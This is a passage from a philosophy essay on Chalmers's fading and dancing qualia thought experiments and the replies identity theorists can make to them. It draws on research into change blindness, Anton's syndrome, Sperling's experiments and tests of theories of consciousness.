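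The equation also creates a difficulty for identity theorists, because it has two stable solutions when L is between −0.25 and 0, one with vivid experience and one with none. If the surgeons put the neurons back, experience would stay at zero until L reached 0 instead of returning at −0.25. At L = −0.1, then, a patient losing neurons would be vividly conscious and a patient regaining them would feel nothing, though both had the same number of neurons. An identity theorist could allow this only if H were itself some physical difference between the two brains.

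It is hard to see what that difference could be. Real brains undergo bifurcations. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes modelling in which self-sustaining activity suddenly appears in a circuit once its neurons excite one another strongly enough. But chips that copy the neurons also copy the strength of their connections, so the circuit in Joe's brain stays on the same side of the threshold as Dave's. The quantity that collapses would have to make no difference to any signal, and the known bifurcations give no reason to think such a quantity exists.

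### Losing parts instead of brightness

An identity theorist who rejects neural holism can say that Joe loses his experience piece by piece. Jacques Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* supports this kind of description with a case that does not involve chips. Parts of a person's brain are removed, but the remainder still receives the signals they would have sent, so it works exactly as it would have in the whole brain. Mallah thinks that as the remainder gets smaller, consciousness can neither stay the same nor stop suddenly, so there must be less and less of it. It need not become dim, although he allows that it might also become fuzzier.

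His example is mental arithmetic. A person with an intact brain adds two numbers and thinks, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." A person without the parts that handle the last digits thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and that she didn't need to carry. She is not aware of a blank, because she receives the same signals as if the rest of the sum had been there. Similarly, someone who has lost her visual system but kept the areas that form beliefs about experience will believe that she sees.

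Mallah is a functionalist and does not think that silicon would remove any experience. But he points out that an opponent of functionalism can borrow the idea and say that only the neural part of Joe's brain is conscious. With his visual neurons replaced, Joe has a headache as bad as Dave's, hears the crowd at full volume and sees nothing. This is a more natural claim for an identity theorist than that Joe sees pink, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what neurons do in a person with a headache. Joe is right about his headache, but he still makes a very large mistake about his sight, of the kind Mogensen introduced holism to avoid.

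Mallah's case would help identity theorists more if it showed that functionalists must accept such mistakes too, because Joe's mistakes would then not count against identity theory in particular. Mallah argues that functionalists must, partly by using a puzzle from the computer scientist Mark Bishop. Bishop imagined taking an already artificial brain and replacing its components with ones that run through a fixed sequence of states, whatever signals arrive. Chalmers answered that this would gradually destroy the person's beliefs along with her experience, so she would never be rational while holding false beliefs about what she feels. Mallah replies that this answer fails if the replacement spares the areas where beliefs form.

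Chalmers can reasonably reply that the partial brain gets the right signals only because somebody has arranged for them to arrive. If a device works them out from moment to moment, as the missing parts would have done, it is doing those parts' job, and a functionalist can say that the person still sees. If the signals come from a recording, they are right only as long as nothing unexpected happens. If a fan threw a drink at her, she would carry on as though he hadn't, whereas Joe would duck. Her reasoning is not in working order, and Chalmers never claimed that people like her are right about their experience.

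## The switch between a neural and a silicon circuit: dancing qualia

Even if nobody like Joe is possible and Robot is conscious, Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. An identity theorist could accept this, because she says that seeing red is a kind of neural activity and need not say that Robot sees nothing. People with brains between Dave's and Robot's might see a range of purples, and Chalmers concedes that they would not be badly wrong about their experience, since they would see two different shades where they claimed to. He offers the Dancing Qualia Argument to rule out such a difference between Dave's and Robot's experiences.

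### How the switch works

To refute the claim that two functional isomorphs can have different experiences, Chalmers first assumes that it is true. From the series of brains between Dave and Robot, he picks those in which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the neurons, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90, which divides the series into ten steps. He argues that in at least one step, the difference in experience must be large enough for a person to notice if they had both experiences.

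Suppose, for illustration, that red and blue are thirty just-noticeable differences apart. If each of the ten steps changed Robot's experience by less than one such difference, all ten together would change it by less than ten, and Robot would still see something fairly close to red. To get to blue, at least one step has to change the experience by three or more. A route through green would only increase the total.

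The brains on either side of that step differ by at most a tenth. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that one is Dave's ordinary brain and the other belongs to Bill. Bill's brain is like Dave's except for one small silicon region, but Bill sees blue where Dave sees red. The argument then puts both brains in one head.

1. Surgeons copy Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup for the neural circuit that does the same job.
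2. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of Dave's brain, which keeps them in step, but only one at a time can send signals back. A switch determines which.
3. Before anyone flips the switch, Dave sees a red apple. The backup has no effect on his brain, and Chalmers remarks that he might as well have eaten it.
4. After the flip, Dave's brain is the same as Bill's, apart from an idle piece of neural tissue that the surgeons could destroy. So Dave sees a blue apple.
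5. The rest of Dave's brain receives the signals it would have received anyway. He does not start, exclaim or lose his train of thought.
6. If the surgeons flip the switch back and forth, red and blue "dance" before Dave's eyes while he looks straight at the apple and notices nothing.

Like the case against Joe, this argument depends on the premise that rational, attentive people judge their experience correctly. But Joe is constantly mistaken, whereas Dave would fail to notice his experience changing from moment to moment while he paid full attention to it. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". He also used the switch against absent qualia, because if experience faded along the series, flipping the switch at some stage would change Dave's colours from vivid to tepid and back.

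An identity theorist who grants that such a circuit is possible will find it hard to deny that Dave's experience changes. If seeing red is activity in the neurons that the surgeons bypass, Dave stops seeing red when they flip the switch.

Mogensen's account of vagueness helps the identity theorist only if silicon produces no experience at all. Wherever we draw the line for brain activity, a flip that crosses it then ends Dave's experience, so he cannot notice the change. Mogensen contrasts such gaps with the dancing cases, in which the person is conscious throughout. If silicon produces blue instead of nothing, Dave is conscious on both sides of the line.

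### What the switch cannot test

Chalmers lists four kinds of difference that his argument does not exclude, one of which is speed. A circuit from a much faster or slower isomorph would not work in Dave's head, so the surgeons would have to use a version running at his speed. The argument therefore leaves open that a change of speed might turn an experience of red into one of blue, though Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else could.

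Flipping the switch also leaves Dave's history unchanged, including where he was born. If experience depended on history, someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a distant event could affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. Tye's appeal to evolutionary history relies on this kind of difference.

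The argument also allows very mild inversions. There may be only nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no two neighbours distinguishable, so the subject need not notice any single step of the replacement. The surgeons could replace more of the brain at each step, but if they replaced half of it at once, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 per cent might be safe. He adds that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, in which case the surgeons could replace that whole area at once.

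Finally, experience at the unattended edge of Dave's visual field might change without his noticing. A theorist who relied on this would have to say that an inverted green at the edge turns back to red whenever Dave attends to it.

None of these exceptions is of much use to an identity theorist, because her theory gives her no reason to expect silicon to alter only faint differences of shade, or only what Dave ignores. If the experience of red is a neural state, it is still one when red is at the centre of his attention.

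### Whether Dave would need to remember red

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that the step from a changed experience to a noticeable change confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Their subject, Bob, has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex. They call the whole system CarboBob when the neural cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so flipping the switch changes the experience, but van Heuveln et al. deny that either system has an experience of change.

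The distinction is real. If a night guard with a headache hands over to a day guard without one, the person at the desk is no longer in pain, but neither guard has felt a pain stop. The comparison fits Dave poorly, though, because the guards share only a desk, while nine-tenths of Dave's brain keeps working through the flip, including the neurons involved in his headache and his thoughts about lunch. People survive small strokes in the visual cortex, so it would be odd if replacing the same tissue with a working circuit produced a new person. This is why Chalmers kept the replaced part small.

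But the objection does not depend on there being two people. Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against arguing about the number, since one could reasonably count persons by their physical make-up or by their organization, and either choice settles the dispute in advance. They ask only whether the newly connected system would experience a change. They answer that it would not, and their main reason concerns memory.

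To notice that the apple has changed colour, Dave must compare how it looks now with how it looked before. On their view, people recall a visual experience by reconstructing it, using some of the same mechanisms that produced it. Those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which the switch replaces. SiliBob therefore sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as blue, so to him it has never changed. Similarly, someone wearing blue-tinted glasses who compares an apple with yesterday's photograph of it will find that they match, because the glasses tint both.

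If memory works this way, Dave is right about what he sees now and right that it matches what he recalls. He is wrong only about what the apple looked like before the flip. It is strange for an attentive person to be wrong about the previous second, but the surgery explains the mistake, and Dave is less out of touch with his experience than Joe.

This reply does not cover a case in which the backup circuit serves only the left half of Dave's visual field. If he fixes his eyes on the middle of the apple when someone flips the switch, the left half turns blue in his experience and the right half stays red. He needs no memory to compare the two halves, since he sees both at once. Yet he will insist that the apple is the same colour all over, because the rest of his brain receives the signals that a uniformly red apple would produce. An identity theorist can appeal to memory to explain why Dave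 misses a change over time, but here he is wrong about his present experience, so she has to fall back on Block's defence of Joe or on Mogensen's holism.

The paper's second thought experiment replaces Bob's entire brain. At each flip of the switch, a copy in the other material comes into existence and the old brain disappears. SiliBob could just as well have existed without any CarboBob before him, so he has no access to what CarboBob saw. The argument is persuasive about whole brains, but Chalmers had already excluded replacements of half the brain or more, and it does not show what happens to somebody who keeps most of his neurons.

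A third argument is stronger. Any experience of change that SiliBob had would have to correspond to some physical state of his, and he would be in that same state if his silicon cortex had been connected all along. In that case he would notice no change, so he notices none now. Chalmers could accept nearly all of this, because he too says that nothing in Dave's brain could correspond to the thought that his qualia have just flipped. The disagreement is over whether such an unnoticed change is absurd. Van Heuveln and colleagues have shown that Chalmers needs a further premise, that a person whose experience changes greatly under his full attention can notice it, but not that this premise is false of ordinary people.

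### No concept for the difference

In the blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) explains why the premise might fail for Dave even if it holds for everyone else. He uses a deliberately crude model in which a single biological module introspects by querying other parts of the brain about what is going on in them. If the surgeons replace only the part responsible for red, the module gets exactly the response it would have got from the neurons. He compares this with looking at a red tree through a device that converts its red light to green. Even with excellent eyesight, you would understandably take the tree to be green.

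The comparison suits an identity theorist because she takes introspection to be a process in which some neural states cause others, so anything that imitates the causes can mislead it. It will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks we are aware of our experience directly, without anything like light travelling between us and it. She would say that an experience of blue, unlike a tree, cannot seem different from how it is.

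Schwitzgebel also considers a model in which what we experience depends on what the module itself represents. To make Dave's qualia dance, the surgeons would then have to build a silicon copy of the module. His experience would differ somewhat between the two modules, but because they work in the same way, he would have "no concept or memory suited to track the difference". Similarly, if we look at a shade of maroon, blink, and then see a slightly different maroon, we may not notice the change because our colour concepts and memory are too coarse.

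Schwitzgebel admits that the difference between red and green is much larger than this. Dave also has a concept of blue, which he applies to the sky. He lacks a concept that responds to the difference between blue in silicon and red in neurons, because his concepts respond to signals and the signals are the same. So the maroon example shows that experience can vary in ways our concepts don't capture, but the identical signals have to explain Dave's case, as they did in the example of the tree.

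### How much people miss

People can overlook surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at, which psychologists call change blindness. In the usual experiments, the change coincides with a blink or a brief blank screen. People can also miss a change that happens in full view if it is slow enough, as Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) found in a series of online experiments reported in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*.

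Each participant watched a 20-second video made from a cartoon scene. A large object or surface near the centre, such as a car, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. One to three other things changed in about a second each, to give people something to report. The researchers told participants to look for changes and afterwards asked what changes, if any, they had noticed. They counted any mention of a change in the coloured area as noticing the colour change.

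| What changed | Participants analysed | Changes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, over 16 seconds | 923, one video each | 12% |
| Other things, quickly, in the same videos | The same 923 | 44% |
| Yellow to orange, over 16 seconds, three videos | 50 | None |
| The same yellow to orange, quickly | 32 | Nearly 80% |
| Colour, over 16 seconds, with no quick changes | 58, three videos each | 2.3% |

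Like Dave, the participants were awake, rational and trying to spot changes, and the change they faced was large and central. In a version with five videos in a row, Frey and colleagues asked 50 people to fix their eyes on a central mark at the start and end of each video, and only one noticed any slow change. This makes it less plausible that everybody was looking in the wrong place.

The differences between the two cases matter more than the similarities. Dave's experience of the apple changes instantly, and most people noticed the yellow-to-orange change when the researchers made it quickly. The signals reaching the participants' eyes and brains also changed, so they could have noticed the slow change, and someone who knew what to look for would probably have noticed it on a second viewing. Dave could not notice his change however many times he looked. Chalmers's principle is that an attentive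 person should be able to notice a significant change, so people who could have noticed one but didn't are not counterexamples.

It is also uncertain how many of them really failed to notice. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* examines a related phenomenon, in which people miss an unexpected object because they are attending to something else. People who denied seeing anything unusual could still guess the object's colour or location better than chance, partly because people in such experiments tend to say no when they are unsure. This test would not work on Dave, because his guesses would be the same with either circuit connected.

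Philosophers also disagree about what people experience during change blindness. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, takes it to support the view that we are wrong about how rich our visual experience is. On this view, we think we see a whole scene in detail because we can get any detail by moving our eyes, and a participant who missed the change may not have had a vivid yellow experience that turned into a vivid orange one. This removes the apparent example of an unnoticed change in experience, but it implies that people are widely mistaken about their present experience, which Chalmers would be no more willing to accept.

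Several of the same researchers, this time with Block, studied what people remember when they miss a slow change. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed similar videos and covered the picture as soon as each ended. They then uncovered it, sometimes with a different colour in the critical area, and asked whether that area looked the same as just before it disappeared. In one experiment with 417 people, 96.6 per cent missed the slow change.

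When the cover was plain grey, people accepted the final colour more often than the initial one. When the cover was a busy new picture, which disrupts short-lived visual memory, they accepted both colours about equally often but usually rejected a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel. Frey and colleagues conclude that people had a precise but easily disrupted memory of the last few moments, and a more durable memory too coarse to distinguish yellow from orange. Even if people had compared the two memories, they might not have discovered the change.

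These results support van Heuveln and colleagues' assumption that noticing a change depends on having the right sort of memory. But people's memories failed because they were too fragile or too coarse, whereas Dave's would fail because the silicon circuit rebuilt them in its own colours. Red and blue are also about as different as the colours that people could tell apart even after the busy picture, so coarse memory would not explain why Dave notices nothing. Coarseness may not be the whole explanation for ordinary people either. About three-quarters of those who watched a slow change from blue to yellow in the earlier study missed it, which suggests that people sometimes don't compare what they see with what they remember.

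### Why our own qualia are not dancing

Chalmers adds that if someone's experience could change without his being able to notice, this might be happening to all of us now. The molecules in a neuron constantly move and are replaced. Evolution would have kept the neuron's function stable, but there is no adaptive reason for properties that don't affect that function to stay the same. If experience depends on those properties, your experience of the apple on your desk may be flickering between red and blue. An opponent who accepts dancing qualia can't reply that you would have noticed. Chalmers sees no principled reason why silicon should affect experience when a change of molecules does not, and concludes that the only principled place to draw the line is at the level of function.

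An identity theorist can reply that seeing red is a kind of neural activity, and that activity can remain the same kind when different molecules take part in it. A lake is still water after rain has replaced what evaporated, but not after someone has filled it with another clear liquid. Similarly, a neuron's activity is still neural after it exchanges one potassium ion for another, but a chip's activity is not neural. She bases her belief that her experience is steady on her theory and whatever neuroscientists can tell her about how stable the activity is, rather than on introspection.

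The strength of this answer depends on which kind the identity theorist chooses. If she identifies seeing red with the activity of cells that have an exact number of receptors in their membranes, the experience will come and go as the number varies. If she identifies it with a pattern of signals, whatever sends them, the chips will have it too. She needs a kind broad enough to include the same brain from one day to the next, but narrow enough to exclude silicon. Mogensen's candidate, a brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, meets both conditions, although it excludes silicon simply by specifying the tissue.

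An identity theorist can't use people's reports to decide which physical changes to ignore. Exchanging one ion for another leaves the reports unchanged, which is a good reason to ignore it, but replacing neurons with chips would leave them unchanged too.

### Chalmers's change of mind

In 1995 Chalmers presented fading qualia as a preliminary to dancing qualia, which he considered the more powerful argument, even against absent qualia. By 2010 he had reversed this ranking. Mogensen, who reports the change, does not give Chalmers's reason, but the objections to the switch suggest one. The claim that Dave would notice a change depends on memory and on comparison over time, and research on change blindness has made it more plausible that these can fail in attentive people. In the fading qualia case, Joe is wrong about the experience he is having now, so the argument does not depend on whether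 he remembers an earlier experience or is the same person as a moment ago.

The new ranking matters to identity theorists because the fading argument does not answer a theorist who says that Robot's headaches feel like something, but not like pain. To refute her, Chalmers needs the switch or something like it. The half-blue apple would supply part of the argument without relying on memory, but it assumes that the surgeons can change the colour of one half without changing the other, and a theorist who accepts neural holism will deny that they can.

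## Real people who misjudge or cannot report their experience

Chalmers finds Joe implausible because the real people we know about can generally judge their own experience accurately. But neurologists regularly meet people who are badly wrong about what they can see. Some psychology experiments also show, on one reading, that healthy people experience more than they can report. An identity theorist can use both kinds of evidence to argue that Joe is less implausible than Chalmers thinks.

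### Blind patients who say they can see

People with Anton's syndrome are completely blind and do not know it. Usually a stroke has damaged both occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, trace the earliest description to Seneca, who wrote about a woman named Harpaste. She suddenly went blind and kept asking her attendant to move her, saying her rooms were too dark.

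Modern patients make similar claims. When a doctor held up a comb, one man called it a small exercise book. The doctor suggested that the book might be coming from his memory, and he answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book." Another man could not say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, and when the doctor pointed this out, he shouted that he could see well. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old who had bled into the back of the right side of his brain, years after damage on the left. On the fifth day he could give his name, the month and the hospital, and he said he could see. But he did not blink at threatening movements towards his eyes, and when the doctors showed him scissors he reported a white coat. About a month after the stroke he could recognize objects close to his face and admitted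 that his sight was poor.

In *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) point out that most people who go blind from occipital damage know that they are blind. They propose that something else must go wrong too to produce the syndrome. Their patient, a 39-year-old man who tripped over the furniture and told his wife that she had left a mess, also had large lesions in the right frontal and parietal lobes.

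Two studies of many patients also implicate regions outside the visual cortex. Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, analysed 267 lesion locations in people who had lost sight or strength, some of whom were unaware of the loss. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people, they worked out which regions each damaged site normally connects with. Unawareness of either kind of loss was associated with connections to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are involved in memory. Monai (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, instead stresses broken connections between frontal and parietal regions that help control attention.

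Michel and colleagues doubt that one explanation fits every patient. On their account, people discover that they have lost their sight by comparing the visual signals they expect with those that arrive, and revising their beliefs about their vision when the two do not match. Some patients may mistake vivid mental images for sight and so find no mismatch. In others, the lesion that destroyed their sight may also have destroyed their ability to recall or imagine what seeing was like. Still others may have damage to the systems that revise beliefs. Michel and colleagues find older explanations too narrow. For example, if patients denied their blindness to cope with it, it would be odd that people with smaller losses accept the truth as soon as a doctor demonstrates it.

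The argument about Joe depends on which explanation is right. If the man with the comb had a vivid image of an exercise book, he was right that he was having a visual experience and wrong only about where it came from. Joe knows where his experience comes from but is wrong about what it is like. A patient who can no longer recall sight is much more like Joe, because he believes he has visual experience when he has none. Many patients never describe objects that are not there, so at least some of them are probably like this.

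### Whether the patients are rational

Chalmers agrees that people who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience. He replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, so "anything goes", and such a person might as easily believe that she is Napoleon. But Joe draws no strange inferences and is perfectly sensible in conversation.

The patient described by Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues fits this reply very well. He also believed he had been killed by gunshots, and an assessment found serious problems with memory, planning and recognizing errors. The 61-year-old fits it less well because he knew where he was and what month it was, although his doctors could not rule out delirium. Michel and colleagues think that wider cognitive problems contribute to some cases of Anton's syndrome but perhaps not to others.

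Block replies that a rational person's judgments could still fail to match her experience, but he needs better examples than the paralysed patients he mentions. People who have lost part of their sight are stronger examples, because many overlook very large losses and nobody has found much wrong with their reasoning.

| Loss of sight | How many people do not know about it |
|---|---|
| Half the visual field, after a stroke | From 19% to 88% across six studies |
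| Loss from open-angle glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve | About half do not know they have the disease |
| Blind areas at the centre of vision, from macular degeneration | 56% of 153 people in one study, 84% and 98% in others |

One of the studies of people who had lost half their visual field left out anyone with dementia or a psychiatric disorder, tested the rest within a day of the stroke, and still found that 62 per cent were unaware of the loss. Some of the people with macular degeneration had blind areas up to 30 degrees across. Other patients lose all their colour vision without realizing it. One man said every coloured object the doctors showed him was greyish, and blamed the lighting when they told him about the problem. When they asked whether he had found it hard to eat colourless food, he said he had not, because you just know what colour food is, and spinach "is just green".

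These people count against the claim that a sane adult would always notice a drastic change in her experience. But most of them make a different kind of mistake from Joe's. A woman who has lost the left half of her visual field rarely describes things on her left that are not there. She fails to notice that anything is missing, and she usually accepts the loss once a doctor has mapped her field of vision. Joe is more badly mistaken, because he describes the colour of uniforms that he barely sees.

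Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why unnoticed blindness is much harder to accept in Joe's case than in Anton's syndrome, a condition that really exists. If Joe goes blind without knowing it when surgeons replace his visual neurons, he is in much the same position as the patients. Chalmers can point out that damage has cut off the patients' visual signals and probably also impaired whatever would have alerted them to the loss, whereas Joe has lost none of his signals.

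Michel and colleagues summarize their account as "no news is good news", meaning that people go on believing that their vision is fine until they get an error signal. On this account, Joe would notice nothing because the chips send everything that his brain expects, so he never gets one. The account also predicts that people should detect a partial loss more easily than a total one, because they need some working vision to form expectations. Several patients did realize that they were blind only when their sight began to return. Joe can form expectations, and they are always met. An identity theorist can therefore explain Joe's ignorance using a theory that psychologists developed for other reasons. But the theory is about how people detect missing signals, so a functionalist can accept all of it and say that Joe detects no loss because he has not lost anything.

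### Two concepts of consciousness

To say that Joe's experience has faded while his judgments stay the same, we need to separate two things people call consciousness. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, defines phenomenal consciousness as experience, and calls a representation in the brain access-conscious if it is "poised for direct control of reasoning, reporting and action". Normally the two go together. When you see a red light, you experience red, and you can also say that the light is red and stop the car.

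Block describes a patient with the reverse of Anton's syndrome who may have access to visual information without any visual experience. The man believes he is blind, and he does no better than chance at telling whether a room is lit. Yet he can read single words and recognize faces if they appear in the upper right part of his visual field. He denies seeing them and says only that "it clicks".

Block's example of experience without access is a refrigerator's hum. When it stops, you feel that you had been hearing it all along without noticing. One explanation is that you experienced the hum but were not attending to it enough for it to guide what you said or thought. Block does not claim this explanation is correct. You may instead have had a moderate amount of both experience and access, with the two rising and falling together.

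Two concepts can apply to the same thing, as "water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O" do, but one term can also cover two different things. Block describes seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters who used one term for both heat and temperature. One source came out hotter when they tested whether each would melt paraffin, and another came out hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. If "conscious" also covers two different things, an identity theorist can say that experience is one kind of brain activity and access is another, and that the surgery changes experience but preserves access.

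She needs evidence that they are in fact different in the brain, and damaged brains provide less of it than one might hope. Block (2001) describes a patient who sees a face on the left when it is shown alone, but acknowledges only the object on the right when there is one on each side. The face the patient denies seeing activates the visual areas for object recognition in the same places, and with the same timing, as a face the patient does see. Block also mentions monkeys that behaved as if blind after surgeons removed much of their cortex, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, but spared most of those visual areas. The patient and the monkeys may have had experiences that they could not use, or activity in those areas may not be enough for experience. Scans cannot decide between these possibilities unless we already know which activity is experience.

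### Flashed letters and rectangles

Block's best-known argument therefore relies on healthy people. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only four or five. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters vanished, to tell people which row to report. They could now name about three of the four letters in the chosen row. Since they did not know the row beforehand, they must have had about three letters available from every row, or nine of the twelve. If the tone came a second late, they did no better than without it.

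Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme found a longer-lasting effect in 2003. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, some upright and some lying flat, followed by a blank screen and then a second set of rectangles. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people had to say whether it had turned. Someone who remembers four of the eight and guesses about the rest will be right 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers corrected for guessing to estimate how many rectangles people had kept track of.

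| When the pointer appeared | Rectangles people could keep track of |
|---|---|
| While the first set was on the screen | Nearly all eight |
| On the blank screen, up to 1.5 seconds after the first set vanished | Six or seven |
| With the second set | About four |

Block drew his conclusion in a 2007 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which appeared with 32 commentaries. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

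1. People say that they see all of the letters or rectangles, and not just a few.
2. They must take in the details of nearly all of them, because they can answer a question about any one after the display has gone.
3. They can hold only about four items in working memory, the short-term store that reporting and reasoning draw on.
4. So they experience the details of more items than they can access at once. Experience "overflows" access.

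Critics attack the second step of the argument, which does not mention experience. Perhaps people see only a sketch of the display, a crowd of letter-like shapes, until the tone directs them to one row. The details of the other rows would then be in the brain without being experienced. De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) tested something like this by putting unexpected false letters into the parts of Sperling-style displays that people did not have to report. People still felt they had seen only real letters, which suggests that they filled in the rest from fragments and expectations.

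A late cue can also affect whether people see something at all. In 2013 Sergent and colleagues showed people one barely visible striped patch and drew their attention to its location as much as 0.4 seconds after it had gone. The cue made people better at judging the patch and more likely to say they had seen it. So the tone in Sperling's experiment may have produced a detailed experience of the row, rather than just giving people access to one they already had. Block can object that people would presumably notice one row of letters suddenly becoming sharp. But if the details arrive within a fraction of a second, people may think they saw them from the start.

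Neither reading fully supports the identity theorist. If Block is right, people experience more than they report, whereas Joe reports more than he experiences. Sperling's participants also make no mistake on this reading, because they say they saw all the letters and they did. The sketch reading is more useful for defending the possibility of Joe, because it implies that ordinary, attentive people believe they have seen twelve sharp letters when they have seen a few letters and a blur. That is Joe's mistake on a small scale, although it would be odd for Block's opponents to have the better evidence for it.

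The experiments also do not address a large part of Joe's condition. Participants could report any row that Sperling chose, though not all of them. In Block's terms, the details of each row were poised to control what they said. The results may show that people do not access everything they experience, but they do not show that people have experiences that no question would help them access, as Joe does.

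Healthy people can also give misleading ratings of what they see. Block discusses experiments by Rahnev and colleagues in which people judged striped patterns. The researchers raised the contrast of the unattended patterns until people judged them as accurately as the attended ones. People then rated the unattended patterns as more visible. Other researchers concluded that these patterns really looked clearer, but Block suspects that people were reporting how confident they felt. Without attention, the brain's signal varies more from trial to trial, so it more often crosses the threshold at which a person will say she saw something. If he is right, healthy people's visibility ratings do not always match how things look to them. The discrepancy is small, and a better question might remove it.

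### Two theories of which activity is experience

Whether Sperling's participants experienced the letters they could not name depends on what turns visual processing into experience. *Theories of Consciousness*, a 2009 survey by Block, describes the global workspace theory in terms of suppliers and consumers. Perceptual systems supply representations, and systems for reporting, reasoning, deciding and remembering consume them. According to the theory, a representation becomes conscious when long-range connections, especially with frontal cortex, keep it active and make it available to all the consumers at once. The workspace holds only a few items at a time. A letter that never enters the workspace may leave traces in the visual system, but the person does not experience the letter in detail.

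Victor Lamme, one of the three researchers behind the rectangle experiment, thinks experience begins earlier. Signals from the eye first travel forward through the visual areas, and the later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones. Lamme holds that this local feedback at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even if the activity never spreads to the frontal areas needed for report. On his theory, people can experience all the letters, and the patient who denied seeing the face on the left may have experienced it.

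Block's view of vision is close to Lamme's, although he treats the need for feedback to lower visual areas as speculative. He admits that current proposals about what separates conscious from unconscious perception, such as higher activity or feedback, do not explain much.

A local theory gives an identity theorist a natural explanation of how experience and report can separate, but it gives her no reason to think that Joe's experience has faded. The chips in Joe's visual cortex send signals forward and back just as his neurons did, so the loops are still there. To conclude that his experience has faded, she has to add that the loops must run through neurons, and neither Sperling's nor Landman's results support that claim.

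### The Cogitate tests

Researchers have recently tested some of these ideas directly through adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what results would count against each theory. The Cogitate consortium set up one such collaboration between the global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and predicts that its physical basis in humans lies mainly at the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published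 in *Nature*, reports the results. Chalmers co-authored both papers with leading supporters of the two theories.

The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside it. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the workspace has to update each time. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as the picture was there.

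Both theories were partly wrong. Activity in parts of the occipital and temporal lobes did last as long as the picture, but Ferrante and colleagues did not find the lasting synchronization. They found prefrontal activity when the pictures appeared, but generally no burst when the pictures vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, points out that poor measurement cannot easily explain the missing burst, since other areas responded clearly when the picture vanished and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. The consortium did not name a winner, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

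The missing burst mildly supports Block's view. If experience changed when the picture vanished but the prefrontal cortex did not respond, experience may depend less on that region than workspace theorists thought. Ferrante and colleagues also found only limited information in the prefrontal cortex about some features of the pictures, though people were presumably seeing those features. But the participants saw the pictures plainly and could have described them, so the experiment did not test whether people can have experiences that they cannot access.

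The next round may not provide that test either. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments allow much finer control over the brain, but a mouse cannot report whether a picture looked vivid or faint.

### How close any of these people come to Joe

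A real-life Joe would have to be permanently wrong about his experience in all of his senses, have no way of finding out, and have a brain that processes information normally.

| Person | What she is wrong about | For how long | Whether she can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with Anton's syndrome | All of her sight | Days to years | Usually, often as some sight returns |
| Patient who has lost half her visual field | Half of her sight | Sometimes months | Usually, when a doctor demonstrates it |
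| Sperling's participant, on the sketch reading | The detail of some letters | A moment | Only through an experiment |
| Joe | Sight, hearing, smell and pain | For good | Never |

A person can be wrong about her whole field of vision for years, and many people who reason normally are wrong about half of theirs for a while. Chalmers can therefore no longer assume that a drastic loss of experience would be obvious to any sensible person. He has to limit the claim to sensible people whose brains receive and compare all the usual signals. The narrower claim is still reasonable, and none of the patients is a counterexample to it, since each has lost signals or the ability to use them.

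The medical literature contains nobody like Joe, but that is little evidence that there could be no such person. Doctors discover that someone is wrong about her sight because she walks into furniture, misnames a watch or misses a light on the left of a screen. If her experience changed without any change in how her brain processed information, she would pass every test and never come to a neurologist's attention.

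The patients do not show that experience depends on neurons themselves, either. A stroke that destroys someone's visual cortex also stops its signals, so a functionalist can attribute the loss of experience to the missing signals and an identity theorist to the missing cells.

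## A volunteer who reports that nothing has changed

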